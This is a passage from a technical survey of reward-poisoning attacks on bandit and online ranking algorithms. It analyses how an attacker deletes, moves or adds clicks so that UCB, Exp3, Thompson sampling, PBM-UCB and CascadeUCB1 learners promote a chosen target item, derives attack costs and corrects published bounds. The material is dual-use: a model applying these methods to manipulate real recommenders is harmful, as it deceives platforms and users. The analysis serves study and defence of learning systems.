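An ordinary regret guarantee is not enough to support that claim. The guarantee covers rewards drawn from fixed distributions, which is what the oracle attack gives the learner. Here article 1's rewards drift upwards as the estimates improve, from about −0.52 on the first showing to 0.05 on the hundredth, approaching the target's 0.10. A learner could have logarithmic regret on every ordinary bandit problem and still behave quite differently when it detects such a drift.

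The drift also seems to make the attack's cost against UCB grow faster than log T. Ignoring noise, after N pulls article 1's average is below the target's by roughly 4σ sqrt(log N / N), while its bonus is 3σ sqrt(log t / N). UCB keeps pulling article 1 until 16 log N reaches 9 log t, when N is about t^(9/16). The attack would still succeed, because T^(9/16) is o(T), but its cost would grow like a power of T. Subtracting a small fixed amount more each time, as the oracle attack does, would limit UCB to order log T pulls of article 1.

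The simulations are consistent with this, though 100,000 rounds are too few to distinguish logarithmic growth from growth as a small power of the number of rounds. With two arms and σ = 0.1, the universal attack cost slightly more than Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy and much more than their attack on UCB. Liu and Shroff also ran the universal attack successfully against Thompson sampling, so Zuo's remark that no earlier work explicitly studied attacks on that learner is incorrect.

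### Learners that expect arbitrary losses

Some bandit algorithms do not assume that rewards come from fixed distributions. In the adversarial bandit problem, the environment fixes an arbitrary loss between 0 and 1 for every arm in every round before the run starts. Regret is then the learner's total loss minus that of the best single arm in hindsight. The standard algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight for each arm, picks an arm with probability proportional to its weight, and then shrinks that arm's weight according to its loss. Its regret is of order sqrt(T).

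*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that adversarial bandit algorithms are also vulnerable to attack. The attacker sees the chosen arm and its loss, and must keep the altered loss between 0 and 1. It knows only that the learner's regret is of order T^α, where ½ ≤ α < 1.

The attack is simplest when the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum. The attacker leaves the target's loss alone and reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner picks another arm. The learner sees only the loss of the arm it picked, so this is the same to it as if the environment had set all the other arms' losses to 1 in advance. Its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, so the drift that causes a problem for Liu and Shroff's theorem does not matter here. Total regret is at most M × T^α for some constant M, and each non-target pull adds at least ρ to it, so the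 learner makes at most M × T^α / ρ non-target pulls. The attacker changes the loss by at most 1 on each of these pulls, so the attack cost has the same bound, which is lower for a better learner (one with a smaller α).

If the target's loss can be 1, the attacker has no room to make the other arms look worse, so it must also lower the target's loss, and do so in nearly every round. Ma and Zhou's attacker caps the target's loss at 1 − t^(α+ε−1), choosing ε between 0 and 1 − α, which leaves the target with a small advantage that shrinks over time. A larger advantage drives the learner off the other arms sooner but requires a larger change each time the learner picks the target. The best balance is ε = (1 − α)/2, which gives a total change of order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3 that is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 at a million rounds ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for sqrt(T).

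The lower bound uses two arms with losses of 0 and 0.5, where the second is the target. When Exp3 picks the first arm and receives a loss ℓ, the arm's probability falls by at most ηℓ, where η is the learning rate. It does not fall when Exp3 picks the other arm. The first arm's true loss is zero, so any loss the learner receives from it comes from the attacker. Its probability starts at ½ and must come close to zero, so the attacker has to add a total loss of about 1/(2η). With η of order T^(−α), Exp3 still has regret of order T^α, and the attacker must add a total loss of at least order T^α.

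Ma and Zhou state the result for attacks that must work on every learner with this regret rate, but for this particular Exp3 the argument applies equally to an attacker who knows the algorithm. The result matches the cost of the simple attack. When the target can have the maximum loss, it is still an open question where the minimum cost lies between T^α and T^((1+α)/2).

A learner with low regret may still be vulnerable. Suppose the target arm's loss is always 1 and the other arm's is 1 − 1/sqrt(T). Choosing the target every time adds only sqrt(T) to the regret, so a regret guarantee of that order doesn't rule it out. Ma and Zhou also tested ExpRb, a version of Exp3 built to withstand a set amount of tampering. With losses of 0.5 for the target and 0 for the other arm, their attack made ordinary Exp3 choose the target in 98.5% of a million rounds, at a total attack cost of 14,500. When ExpRb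 was set to withstand tampering of T^0.5, or 1,000, it chose the target in 98.3% of rounds, at an attack cost of 17,300. When it was set to withstand T^0.9, or about 251,000, it chose the target in 63.2%, at an attack cost of 368,000. Both attacks exceeded the tampering ExpRb was set to withstand, so the runs show how it degrades beyond its guarantee, not that the guarantee fails.

### Attacking without seeing the learner's choices

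*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) studies an attacker who must set the rewards of all the arms before the learner draws one, and who never finds out which arm the learner drew. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any arm's reward, even if the learner draws a different arm.

The attack has three phases. For the first C1 rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0. For the next C2 rounds, it sets the target's reward to 1 and all the others to 0. After that, it does nothing. The first phase reverses the usual tactic of keeping the learner away from the better arms. Because all the arms look equally bad, the learner tries each one many times and sees a long run of zeros from it.

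In the paper's simulation, about 17 zeros for each arm were enough. The two arms had means of 0.9 and 0.8, T was 50,000, and the UCB learner used a bonus of sqrt(log T / N_i). After the first phase of 34 rounds, the better arm has an average of 0 and a bonus of sqrt(10.8 / 17), so its index is 0.798, just below the target's true mean of 0.8. In the second phase, 66 rounds of perfect rewards bring the target's average back to about 0.8. The better arm can't regain the lead unless UCB pulls it, and UCB almost never does. In total, the attacker changes the rewards in 100 of the 50,000 rounds.

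By the same calculation, an arm needs about log T / μ_L² zeros before its bonus drops below the target's mean, so the total for UCB is of order L log T / μ_L². Xu and colleagues prove the same order for Thompson sampling with Beta distributions. The total rises as the target's mean falls. For the ten-article site with a million visitors and a target click rate of 0.10, it is about 14,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Against epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration probability ε, the total is of order Tε/μ_L + L, up to logarithmic factors. If ε is T^(−1/3), a usual choice, the total grows like T^(2/3).

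An observation-free attacker still needs to know T, the algorithm and the mean rewards to choose C1 and C2. For unknown means, Xu and colleagues offer a variant in which the attacker estimates the target's mean during the first phase. Its stopping rule depends on how often the learner has pulled the target, which an observation-free attacker is not supposed to see. Counting rounds would probably work instead, because in their protocol the environment produces a reward for every arm in every round, and the attacker can see all of them.

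The same paper also proves a broader but weaker theorem about "mean-based" algorithms. These algorithms choose arms using only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. They favour higher averages and become less likely to pick an apparently inferior arm as its pulls accumulate. For every such algorithm with sublinear regret, some bandit problem exists in which tampering with o(T) of the T rounds causes regret of order T. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker can choose the target or succeed on every problem.

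Exp3 is not mean-based, and it withstands this kind of attack. Altering o(T) whole rounds changes any arm's total reward by only o(T), so Exp3's regret, measured in the unaltered rewards, stays sublinear. Ma and Zhou's attacker defeats Exp3 because it acts after the learner chooses, so it needs to alter an arm's reward only in rounds when the learner picks that arm.

### The costs side by side

The table leaves out constants and factors of log log T. "Size" means the cost is the summed size of the changes, and "rounds" means it is the number of altered rounds, so the two kinds of entry are not directly comparable.

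| Attack | Learner | What the attacker knows | Changes bounded? | Cost | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo | UCB | Algorithm, σ, each choice and reward | No | Size: σL sqrt(log T) + sum of gaps | sqrt(log T) |
| Zuo | Thompson sampling, normal version | Algorithm, σ, each choice and reward | No | Size: L sqrt(log T) + sum of gaps + L(σ+1) sqrt(log(L/δ)) | sqrt(log T) |
| Jun and colleagues | Epsilon-greedy, exploration cL/t | Algorithm but not its exploration schedule, σ, each choice and reward | No | Size: (sum of gaps) × log T + σL sqrt(log T) | gap × log T, for two arms |
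| Liu and Shroff | Any with logarithmic regret, as claimed | σ, each choice and reward | No | Size: sum of (gap + 4β(1)) × log T, as claimed | None for the whole class |
| Ma and Zhou | Any adversarial bandit learner with regret T^α; target's loss at most 1 − ρ | Each choice and loss | Yes | Size: T^α / ρ | T^α |
| Ma and Zhou | The same, with any target | α, each choice and loss | Yes | Size: T^((1+α)/2) | T^α |
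| Xu and colleagues | UCB; Thompson sampling, Beta version | Algorithm, T and the means, but no choices | Yes | Rounds: L log T / μ_L² | None given |
| Xu and colleagues | Epsilon-greedy, constant ε | Algorithm, T and the means, but no choices | Yes | Rounds: Tε/μ_L + L, up to log factors | None given |

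## Attacking UCB when feedback is only click or no click

The most efficient attacks on UCB described so far subtract 1.40 or more from a single reward. That is impossible when feedback is only click or no click, because every recorded reward must be 1 or 0. Zuo and colleagues begin their 2023 paper on ranking with this simpler problem, in which the learner shows each visitor one article. The attacker sees the article and the visitor's response, then decides whether the learner receives a click or a non-click. The attack is measured by the number of responses the attacker changes.

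The attack by Jun and colleagues keeps every non-target arm's average at or below a ceiling, which is the target's average minus 2β(N_L) minus the margin Δ_0. With click feedback, the attack can fail in two ways. Suppose a site has ten articles, half of the visitors who see the target click it, and 80% of those who see a better article, A, click that. After the site has shown the target about 21,000 times, 2β is 0.05 (for δ = 0.05), so with a margin of 0.1 the ceiling is 0.35. By then the learner has shown A 1,000 times and its record contains 350 clicks for A, which puts A's average exactly at the ceiling.

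The next visitor who sees A clicks, which would bring the record to 351 clicks. The ceiling allows 1,001 × 0.35 = 350.35, so the attacker should subtract 0.65 of a click, but it can only remove the whole click or leave it. Leaving it puts the average over the ceiling, while removing it subtracts more than the formula requires.

Suppose the attacker removes the click, and then an unlucky run for the target lowers the ceiling to 0.349. The next visitor to see A doesn't click. The ceiling now allows 1,002 × 0.349 = 349.7 clicks and the record contains 350, so the attacker would have to subtract 0.3 from a reward that is already 0. If the visitor had clicked, the attacker would have had to subtract 1.3 but could have removed only one click. The proof by Jun and colleagues requires the ceiling to hold after every pull, so it no longer works.

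### Falling back on an earlier ceiling

Zuo and colleagues solve this by letting the attacker use an old ceiling when the current one is out of reach. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker computes the number of excess clicks,

γ = (genuine clicks on arm i so far) − (clicks already removed from it) − N_i × (current ceiling, or 0 if the ceiling is negative),

and sets γ to zero if the result is negative. Both N_i and the genuine clicks include the current round. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

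1. If γ is no larger than the visitor's genuine response (1 for a click, 0 for none), the current ceiling is feasible. The attacker rounds γ up to a whole number, removes that many clicks, and stores the current ceiling for arm i.
2. If γ is larger than the response, the attacker computes the excess again with the ceiling it last stored for that arm. It rounds this number up and removes that many clicks, leaving the stored ceiling as it was.

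In the example, the first visitor's click gives γ = 0.65, which is less than 1, so the attacker removes the click and stores the ceiling of 0.35. For the second visitor, γ is 0.3 and the response is 0, so the test fails. The stored ceiling allows 1,002 × 0.35 = 350.7 clicks and the record contains 350, so the attacker does nothing. If that visitor had clicked, the record would have exceeded the stored ceiling by 0.3 clicks, and the attacker would have removed the click.

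Zuo and colleagues call this "conservative estimation" of the target. Whenever the attacker falls back on the stored ceiling, that ceiling is higher than the current one, since a lower or equal ceiling would also fail the test. The attacker therefore temporarily accepts a higher average for arm i.

An old ceiling is as safe as a current one, because the factor of 2 in front of β covers later drops in the target's average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target's average therefore stays at least Δ_0 above every positive ceiling the attacker has stored, throughout the run.

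Early in the run, the attacker removes every click on the other articles. With ten articles and δ = 0.05, 2β is 3.6 after one showing of the target, so the ceiling is far below zero and the algorithm replaces it with zero. For a target with a click rate of 0.5, the ceiling becomes positive after about 216 showings. For article 10 in the running example, whose click rate is 0.10, this takes about 21,000 showings even with a margin of 0.05. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker in practice removes every click on the other nine articles for the whole run.

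### Why the altered feedback is always 0 or 1

Zuo and colleagues prove by induction that the attacker never needs to remove a click that isn't there. The proof is short if one tracks the clicks left in the learner's record.

Suppose that after N pulls of arm i the record contains S clicks for it, and that c is the stored ceiling, with zero in place of any negative value. The claim is that S ≤ N × c after every pull. Before the first pull both sides are zero. Now suppose the claim holds after N pulls, and the next visitor's response is r, either 0 or 1. The excess over the stored ceiling is

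S + r − (N + 1) × c = (S − N × c) + r − c ≤ r − c ≤ r.

Since r is a whole number, rounding the excess up cannot take it above r. The attacker therefore removes nothing after a non-click and at most one click after a click, so the learner always receives 0 or 1. The removal also brings the record down to at most (N + 1) × c, so the claim holds again. If the current ceiling passes the test, γ is at most r by definition, and the same reasoning applies with the current ceiling as the new c.

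The last inequality uses the fact that c is not negative. With a negative ceiling, the attacker might have to remove a click after a non-click.

A simpler rule, which needs no stored ceiling, would give the same protection. The attacker could remove any click that would leave the arm's average above the current ceiling. The average would then never exceed the ceiling that applied when the attacker last kept a click, because later pulls without a recorded click can only lower it.

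### How many pulls and clicks the theorem allows

For clicks, σ = 1/2, so the earlier limit of (9σ²/Δ_0²) × log t on the pulls of arm i becomes 2.25 × log t / Δ_0². Zuo and colleagues round the constant up to 3. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB chooses the target in at least

T − (L − 1) × (1 + (3/Δ_0²) × log T)

rounds. With ten articles, a margin of 0.1 and a million visitors, each non-target article gets at most about 4,146 showings. The nine together get at most about 37,300, which leaves the target with at least 96% of the visitors. With 2.25 in place of 3, the limit would be about 3,110 showings per article and the target's share at least 97%.

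Writing M_i for 1 + (3/Δ_0²) × log h_i, where h_i is the last round in which the current ceiling was feasible for arm i, the theorem bounds the total number of removed clicks by

(1 + (3/Δ_0²) × log T) × sum over non-target arms of (g_i + Δ_0 + 4β(M_i)).

As T grows, this bound is of order log T times the sum of (g_i + Δ_0)/Δ_0². At a million visitors the bound is loose. It includes about 2,120 removed clicks for article 1, but at a click rate of 0.30, that article's 4,146 showings produce only about 1,240 clicks.

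### What the floor at zero costs the attacker

Removing clicks can't push an arm's average below zero. Zuo and colleagues do not work out what this costs the attacker, but it follows from the UCB rule. Suppose the attacker removes every click on arm i. Its average is then zero and its index is just its bonus, so UCB returns to it whenever

1.5 × sqrt(log t / N_i) > (target's average) + (target's bonus).

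If the target's bonus is negligible, arm i gets about 2.25 × log T / μ_L² pulls. This count depends on the target's mean, μ_L, but not on arm i's own mean, because popular and unpopular articles give the learner the same feedback once the attacker has removed all their clicks.

The table shows the result for a million visitors. The last two columns are for a site with ten articles and include the target's bonus, which matters when the target's click rate is very low.

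| Target's click rate | Showings of each other article, by the formula | The same, with the target's bonus | Target's share of visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 124 | 122 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 2,800 | 97.5% |
| 0.01 | 311,000 | 77,000 | 31% |
| 0 | no limit | 100,000 | 10% |

For a target with a click rate of 0.01, the attack still succeeds asymptotically, since log T / μ_L² grows more slowly than T. But the site needs far more than a million visitors for the attack to work. At a hundred million, the target's share reaches about 97%.

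The floor also greatly increases the total change the attacker must make to the rewards. To promote article 10 over a million visits, the attacker has to remove between 3,100 and 4,800 clicks from the other nine articles, depending on their exact click rates. If the attacker could lower each article's first reward without limit, as in Shiliang Zuo's attack, changes totalling about 50 would be enough. The total change in that attack grows only like sqrt(log T).

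*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022) derives the same dependence on the target's mean in a different way. Rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, and the attacker replaces every non-target reward with 0. This makes the target the best arm by a margin of μ_L, so the learner pulls each other arm about log T / μ_L² times. As with the oracle attack, the proof uses only the learner's regret guarantee. For UCB, the expected attack cost is of order (L − 1) × log T / μ_L².

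### Why bounded rewards force a cost of log T

Even an attacker who could make every visitor appear to click the target could not stop UCB from pulling each of the other arms a minimum number of times. The target's average would be 1, so its index would be barely above 1. A fully suppressed arm's bonus exceeds that until the arm has been pulled about 2.25 × log T times, or 31 times in a million rounds. UCB therefore keeps collecting rewards from the other arms throughout the run, and the attacker has to keep cancelling the better arms' advantage. One very low reward would make this repeated manipulation unnecessary, but bounded rewards rule that out.

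Rangi and colleagues prove a formal version for a UCB learner with a larger bonus, sqrt(8 × log t / N_i). Whatever rewards between 0 and 1 the learner receives, it pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times once t is large enough. With ten arms, this guarantee starts at about 645,000 rounds, and at a million rounds it is 13 pulls per arm. The actual number of pulls under attack is far higher, but the guarantee grows with log t, which is enough for the proof. If the attacker changes the rewards by a total of at most (log T)^(1−ε), for some fixed ε > 0, UCB's regret still grows more slowly than T. Making UCB choose a suboptimal target almost always would cause regret proportional to T, so an attacker limited to this total change cannot do it.

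Since the attacks above have an attack cost on the order of log T, this essentially settles how the minimum attack cost against UCB with bounded rewards grows with T. It doesn't show whether the dependence on the target's mean is optimal.

### A target that nobody clicks

If the target's click rate is zero, removing clicks cannot make it look better than the other articles. At best, the attacker brings every average down to zero, and UCB then divides the visitors equally among the ten articles.

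An attacker who can also add clicks has to add some to the target. Suppose the attacker makes a fraction ρ of the target's visitors appear to click. This takes about ρ × T added clicks. UCB shows each of the other articles about 2.25 × log T / ρ² times, and the attacker has to remove the clicks from those showings too. A higher ρ means more added clicks and fewer removed ones. The total number of added and removed clicks is smallest when ρ shrinks roughly like T^(−1/3), and that minimum grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

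With a million visitors and ρ = 0.045, the target gets about 89% of them. The attacker adds about 40,000 clicks and removes between 13,000 and 21,000. The attack still meets the definition of success, but it requires changing at least ten times as many clicks as promoting an article with a genuine click rate of 0.10.

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), the attacker fabricates whole records, but their rewards must still stay within the valid range.

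### The theorem needs a limit on the margin

The theorem of Zuo and colleagues places no upper limit on Δ_0, which cannot be right. With Δ_0 = 10, it would imply that each non-target arm gets at most 1.4 pulls in a million rounds, but UCB with rewards of 0 and 1 has to pull each one about 31 times.

The error comes from replacing negative ceilings with zero. The algorithm does this when it computes the excess, but the inequality behind the theorem omits this step. In that inequality, arm i's average is at most the target's earlier average minus 2β minus Δ_0. When the right-hand side is negative, no average of clicks and non-clicks can satisfy it. The conference version and the preprint both have this problem.

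The algorithm guarantees that arm i's average is at most the larger of the stored ceiling and zero. The target is ahead by at least Δ_0 if some clicks remain in arm i's record, and by its own average, which may be less than Δ_0, if none remain. The limit on pulls should therefore be about 2.25 × log T divided by the square of the smaller of Δ_0 and μ_L.

The proof works if μ_L is greater than Δ_0 and the target has been pulled enough for its observed average to stay above Δ_0. The theorem's bound on pulls also holds for slightly worse targets, because its constant is 3 and the proof needs only 2.25, but it fails for long runs once μ_L drops below about 0.87 × Δ_0. For a target with a click rate of 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 4,146 showings in a million for each of the other nine articles. UCB would show each of them about 77,000 times, even if the attacker removed all their clicks.

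### Whether to leave any clicks

The corrected limit also shows which margin is cheapest. If the attacker keeps the target ahead of arm i by x, UCB pulls arm i about 2.25 × log T / x² times, and the attacker removes a fraction g_i + x of a click per pull on average. The cost for that arm is about

2.25 × log T × (g_i + x) / x².

For an arm at least as good as the target, this falls as x grows, and x can't be larger than μ_L. Removing every click on the arm therefore minimizes the total number removed. If the target has a click rate of 0.5 and its only rival has 0.8, the attacker removes about 97 clicks in a million rounds this way. If the attacker instead uses a margin of 0.1, the rival keeps an average of about 0.39, but UCB then shows it about 2,400 times and the attacker removes about 980 clicks.

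A ceiling above zero can still help the attacker, who can leave alone any arms already well below the target and so alter fewer clicks. It may also make the attack harder to notice. An article that normally gets clicks from 80% of its visitors looks suspicious after 122 showings without a click, but much less so with a click rate of 39%.

Rangi and colleagues acknowledge that setting every reward to zero may lower the rewards too much. They offer a variant that lowers each better arm's rewards by twice its estimated gap. The number of changed rewards then depends on the smallest gap between the target and another arm rather than on the target's mean. If an article on the ten-article site had a click rate of 0.11, its gap from the target would be 0.01, and the factor 1/μ_L² = 100 in the bound would become 1/0.01² = 10,000.

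Zuo and colleagues tested their attack on two arms over 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1. The better arm had a click rate of 0.85, and they varied the target arm's rate from 0.03 to 0.15. They compared it with a modified version of Jun and colleagues' attack that removes a click whenever the computed change is positive. The new attack changed fewer clicks and got the target more pulls.

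These runs hardly test the fallback. Even after 10,000 pulls of the target, 2β is 0.067. With a margin of 0.1, the ceiling is therefore below zero for a target with a click rate of 0.15 or less, barring a very unlikely streak of clicks. As a result, the new attack removed practically every click on the better arm, just as the paper's trivial baseline does. The modified attack would have done the same if it had counted the clicks it actually removed. It probably did worse because it counted the computed changes instead, which can be larger than 1.

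By the same calculation as in the table, UCB would choose the target in about 95% of these rounds when the target's click rate is 0.15 and in about 71% when it is 0.03. At 0.03, the better arm gets about 2,930 pulls on average, slightly more than the theorem's upper bound of 2,764.

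## Removing and moving clicks in ranked lists: position-based and cascade rankers

The learner fills all K places in a ranked list in every round, so an attacker who tries to suppress every item except the target has to delete a very large number of clicks. Suppose the news site now shows each visitor three of its ten articles, and visitors look at the three positions with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.3. An attacker who deletes every click on articles 1 to 9 can get article 10 to the top, but two of the other nine still appear below it for every visitor. The learner rates all nine equally low, so it rotates through them, and visitors keep clicking them. With the click rates from the earlier example, the attacker would have to delete at least 110,000 clicks over a million visitors, and the number grows in proportion to T.

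Zuo and colleagues solve this by having the attacker pick K − 1 companion items at random, which form a set of K items with the target. The attacker deletes clicks only on the L − K items outside this set. Once every outside item looks worse to the learner than every item in the set, the learner fills its K places with the set and shows outside items only when it explores. An attacker with several targets, up to K of them, can put them all in the set in place of companions.

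An attacker can probably change fewer clicks by choosing companions deliberately than by picking them at random. On the news site, article 1 takes the most deletions to suppress, so an attacker who makes it a companion avoids those deletions. A companion less attractive than the target means changing more clicks, because the attacker has to push the items outside the set below the least attractive item in it.

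### The position-based model

Lagrée, Vernade and Cappé (2016), in *Multiple-Play Bandits in the Position-Based Model*, designed the PBM-UCB algorithm to learn from clicks when a missing click is ambiguous. The algorithm takes as given κ_k, the probability that a visitor looks at position k. A site can estimate these probabilities from old logs, since its layout changes less often than its content.

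Each time the learner shows item i at position k, it adds κ_k instead of 1 to a corrected count, Ñ_i. The item's index is then

(clicks on i) / Ñ_i + sqrt( N_i × (1 + ε) × log t / (2 Ñ_i²) ),

where N_i is the number of times the learner has shown the item and ε is a small positive constant. Suppose the site has shown article 10 100 times at the top, 200 times in the middle and 400 times at the bottom, and has recorded 34 clicks. The corrected count is 100 + 120 + 120 = 340, so the estimated attractiveness is 0.10. In round 10,000, with ε = 0.1, the bonus is 0.175. If all 700 showings had been at the top, the bonus would be only 0.085.

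The attack on PBM-UCB applies the rule for single items to each outside item on the list. The attacker compares the item with every member of the set and deletes the largest number of clicks that any comparison requires. Conservative estimation, which falls back on an earlier ceiling, again ensures that the attacker never has to delete a click that didn't occur.

Zuo and colleagues keep the same confidence radius β(N), which is too narrow for a corrected average. The error in a total of N click-or-no-click results can be as large as N × β(N), and the learner divides that total by Ñ instead of N. The radius should be wider by a factor of N/Ñ, which can be as large as 1/κ_K. An attacker who knows the examination probabilities can easily make this correction.

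### Why a rarely seen last position slows the attack

Suppose the learner shows outside item i in round t. At least one member of the set, a, must then be missing from the list, so i's index is at least as high as a's. The attacker has kept i's average at least Δ_0 below a's, so i's bonus must be at least Δ_0. Every showing adds at least κ_K to the corrected count, where κ_K is the examination probability of the last position. Ñ_i is therefore at least κ_K × N_i, and the bonus can reach Δ_0 only while

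N_i ≤ (1 + ε) × log t / (2 κ_K² Δ_0²).

The table applies this limit to a million visitors, ten articles, three places, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1.

| Examination probability of the last position | Factor 1/κ_K² | Showings of each outside article, at most | Target's guaranteed share of visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 760 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3,040 | 97.9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 76,000 | 47% |

The limit assumes that the outside item always appears in the last position. This is nearly true, because a suppressed item that returns to the list usually has the lowest index there.

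One factor of 1/κ_K arises because visitors look at the item in only a fraction κ_K of its showings. The other comes from the cautious bonus, which is sized for outcomes as uncertain as a coin toss, even when a click is very unlikely. Lagrée and colleagues also propose PBM-PIE, which uses tighter confidence bounds. It should stop exploring suppressed items sooner, which would make it easier to attack.

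As κ_K falls, the number of clicks to delete grows more slowly than the number of showings. An outside article with attractiveness 0.15 gets about 114 clicks in 760 showings at the bottom if κ_K is 1, and about 1,140 clicks in 76,000 showings if κ_K is 0.1. The number of clicks to delete therefore grows like 1/κ_K, although the cost bound of Zuo and colleagues contains 1/κ_K².

As with single items, a margin wider than the attractiveness of the worst item in the set doesn't reduce the number of showings any further.

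### Moving a click in the cascade model

Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2015), in *Cascading Bandits*, introduced CascadeUCB1 for the cascade model, in which a visitor stops reading after the first click. If the visitor clicks the item at position 3, the learner records a click for that item, non-clicks for the items at positions 1 and 2, and nothing for the items below. If the visitor clicks nothing, the learner records a non-click for every item on the list. An item's index is the average of its recorded observations plus sqrt(1.5 × log t / n_i), where n_i is the number of those observations.

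Deleting a click therefore affects other items too. Suppose that early in the run the site shows articles 1, 2, 9 and 10, in that order. Articles 9 and 10 are in the attacker's set, article 10 is the target, and a visitor clicks article 1.

| Position | Article | Genuine record | After deleting the click | After moving the click to article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (outside) | Click | No click | No click |
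| 2 | 2 (outside) | Nothing | No click | No click |
| 3 | 9 (companion) | Nothing | No click | Click |
| 4 | 10 (target) | Nothing | No click | Nothing |

If the attacker only deletes the click, the learner's update assumes that the visitor read the whole list and liked nothing, so it records non-clicks for articles 9 and 10, which the visitor never saw. Zuo and colleagues therefore have the attacker place a click on the first member of the set below the deleted click. The target then avoids a false non-click, the companion receives a click, and article 2 receives a non-click without any further change. If no member of the set appears below the deleted click, the attacker doesn't add a click, and any false non-clicks are recorded for items outside the set.

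Moving a click changes two entries, so the total number of changed entries can be up to twice the number of deletions. Zuo and colleagues' cost bound counts only the deletions, but a factor of at most two doesn't affect how the cost grows with T.

Placed clicks cause another problem that the proof does not account for. They raise the averages of items in the set, and the attacker uses those averages to set its ceilings. If a companion's average later falls back towards its true value, an old ceiling may be too high. The allowance of 2β covers chance errors in genuine clicks but not placed clicks. Using only genuine observations to set the ceilings would solve this, because placed clicks can only raise the averages of items in the set above their genuine averages.

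### Items that are on the list but not observed

In the cascade model, the learner can show an item many times without learning anything about it. If the first three articles each attract 30% of the visitors who look at them, only 0.7³ ≈ 34% of visitors reach the fourth. The other 66% don't change the fourth article's average, and its bonus changes only through the slow growth of log t.

The usual argument about UCB limits how often an item is observed, but not how often it is shown. With a margin of 0.1 and a million visitors, CascadeUCB1 can observe a suppressed item only about 2,070 times before the item's bonus falls below the margin. An outside item could still occupy the target's place for much longer if few visitors read that far down the list.

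Zuo and colleagues bound the number of showings by using the learner's regret guarantee. Kveton and colleagues prove that each inferior item adds at most 12 × log T / gap to the regret of CascadeUCB1, plus a constant. After the attack, outside items look worse than items in the set by at least Δ_0, so each outside item can account for at most about 12 × log T / Δ_0 of regret. If each showing of the item costs at least p* × Δ_0, the learner can show it at most

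12 × log T / (p* × Δ_0²)

times.

Zuo and colleagues define p* as μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_(K−1) in both the preprint and the conference version, but this can't be right. The chance of a click on a cascade list is one minus the product of (1 − μ_j) over its items. Replacing an item with one that is worse by Δ_0 therefore lowers this chance by Δ_0 times the probability that the visitor likes none of the other K − 1 items. Kveton and colleagues likewise give the probability of reaching a position as the product of (1 − μ_j) over the items above it. For the bound to hold, p* should be the smallest product of (1 − μ_j) over the other K − 1 items on a list.

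If the other three items each have attractiveness 0.3, the printed formula gives a p* of 0.027 and the correct one gives 0.343. With a margin of 0.1 and a million visitors, the upper bound on showings of each outside item is then about 614,000 with the printed formula and about 48,000 with the correct one, so the published bound is true in this case but weaker than necessary.

The claim is false when the companions are very attractive. Suppose the list has four places, the three companions each have attractiveness 0.9, the target has attractiveness 0.10, and six outside items compete with it for the last place. The printed p* is 0.729, so each outside item should be shown at most 22,700 times, and the target should appear for at least 86% of a million visitors. But only one visitor in a thousand reads as far as the fourth position, so the learner gets about 1,000 observations there, too few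 to distinguish the target from items with no recorded clicks. Under the UCB rule, the target would appear for only about a quarter of the visitors.

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off when choosing companions in the cascade model. It doesn't have to suppress very attractive items if it keeps them as companions, but they also stop most visitors before the last place, where the learner has to learn that the target beats the outside items.

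Counting observations directly gives a better bound than the regret proof. Each time the learner shows an outside item, it observes that item with probability at least the corrected p*. After about 1.5 × log T / Δ_0² observations, the item's bonus is too small to return it to the list. The expected number of showings is therefore at most about 1.5 × log T / (p* × Δ_0²), an eighth of the regret-based figure. This argument also avoids applying a regret guarantee for fixed distributions to feedback that the attacker keeps adjusting.

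### Attacking a ranker without knowing its algorithm

Zuo and colleagues also propose an attack that doesn't depend on an index. When a visitor clicks an outside item, the attacker deletes the click with a certain probability. If the outside item's attractiveness is 0.6 and the target's is 0.3, deleting half of the outside item's clicks lowers its recorded rate to 0.3, so it no longer looks better than the target. In general, the required deletion probability is the difference between the two items' attractiveness divided by the outside item's attractiveness.

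The attacker doesn't know these means, so it uses an upper estimate for the outside item and a lower estimate for the member of the set:

1 − (average of a − β(N_a)) / (average of i + β(N_i)).

It computes this for every member a of the set and uses the largest value, clipped to between 0 and 1. With ten items, δ = 0.05, averages of 0.6 and 0.3 and 1,000 observations of each item, the result is 0.72 instead of 0.5. Until the learner has observed the target about 86 times, β is larger than the target's average of 0.3, and the attacker deletes every click on the outside items.

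In the conference version, Zuo and colleagues state the result for any ranker that chooses suboptimal items at most R(T) times, where R(T) grows more slowly than T. The target then appears in at least T − R(T) rounds, and the attack cost is at most of order

R(T) × sum of (g_i + 4β(1)).

R(T) is of order log T for PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB1. The attack could also apply to rankers such as BatchRank and TopRank, which are built for general click models.

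The attacker doesn't need to know the ranking algorithm, but it must know which click patterns are possible, since an impossible one would expose the attack. It must also know enough about how visitors read the list to compare items fairly. For example, an outside item with attractiveness 0.6 gets clicks in only 18% of its showings at a position that 30% of visitors examine, while a target with attractiveness 0.3 gets clicks in 30% of its showings at the top. An attacker comparing these raw click rates would wrongly conclude that it had no clicks to delete.

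This attack only deletes clicks, which creates a further difficulty under cascade feedback. Suppose the outside item, with attractiveness 0.6, is directly above the target, with 0.3, and the attacker deletes half of the outside item's clicks. The learner records a click rate of 0.30 for the outside item, but it also records false non-clicks for the target, whose rate falls to 0.17. The attacker therefore has to delete more clicks or place some on the target, as in the attack on CascadeUCB1.

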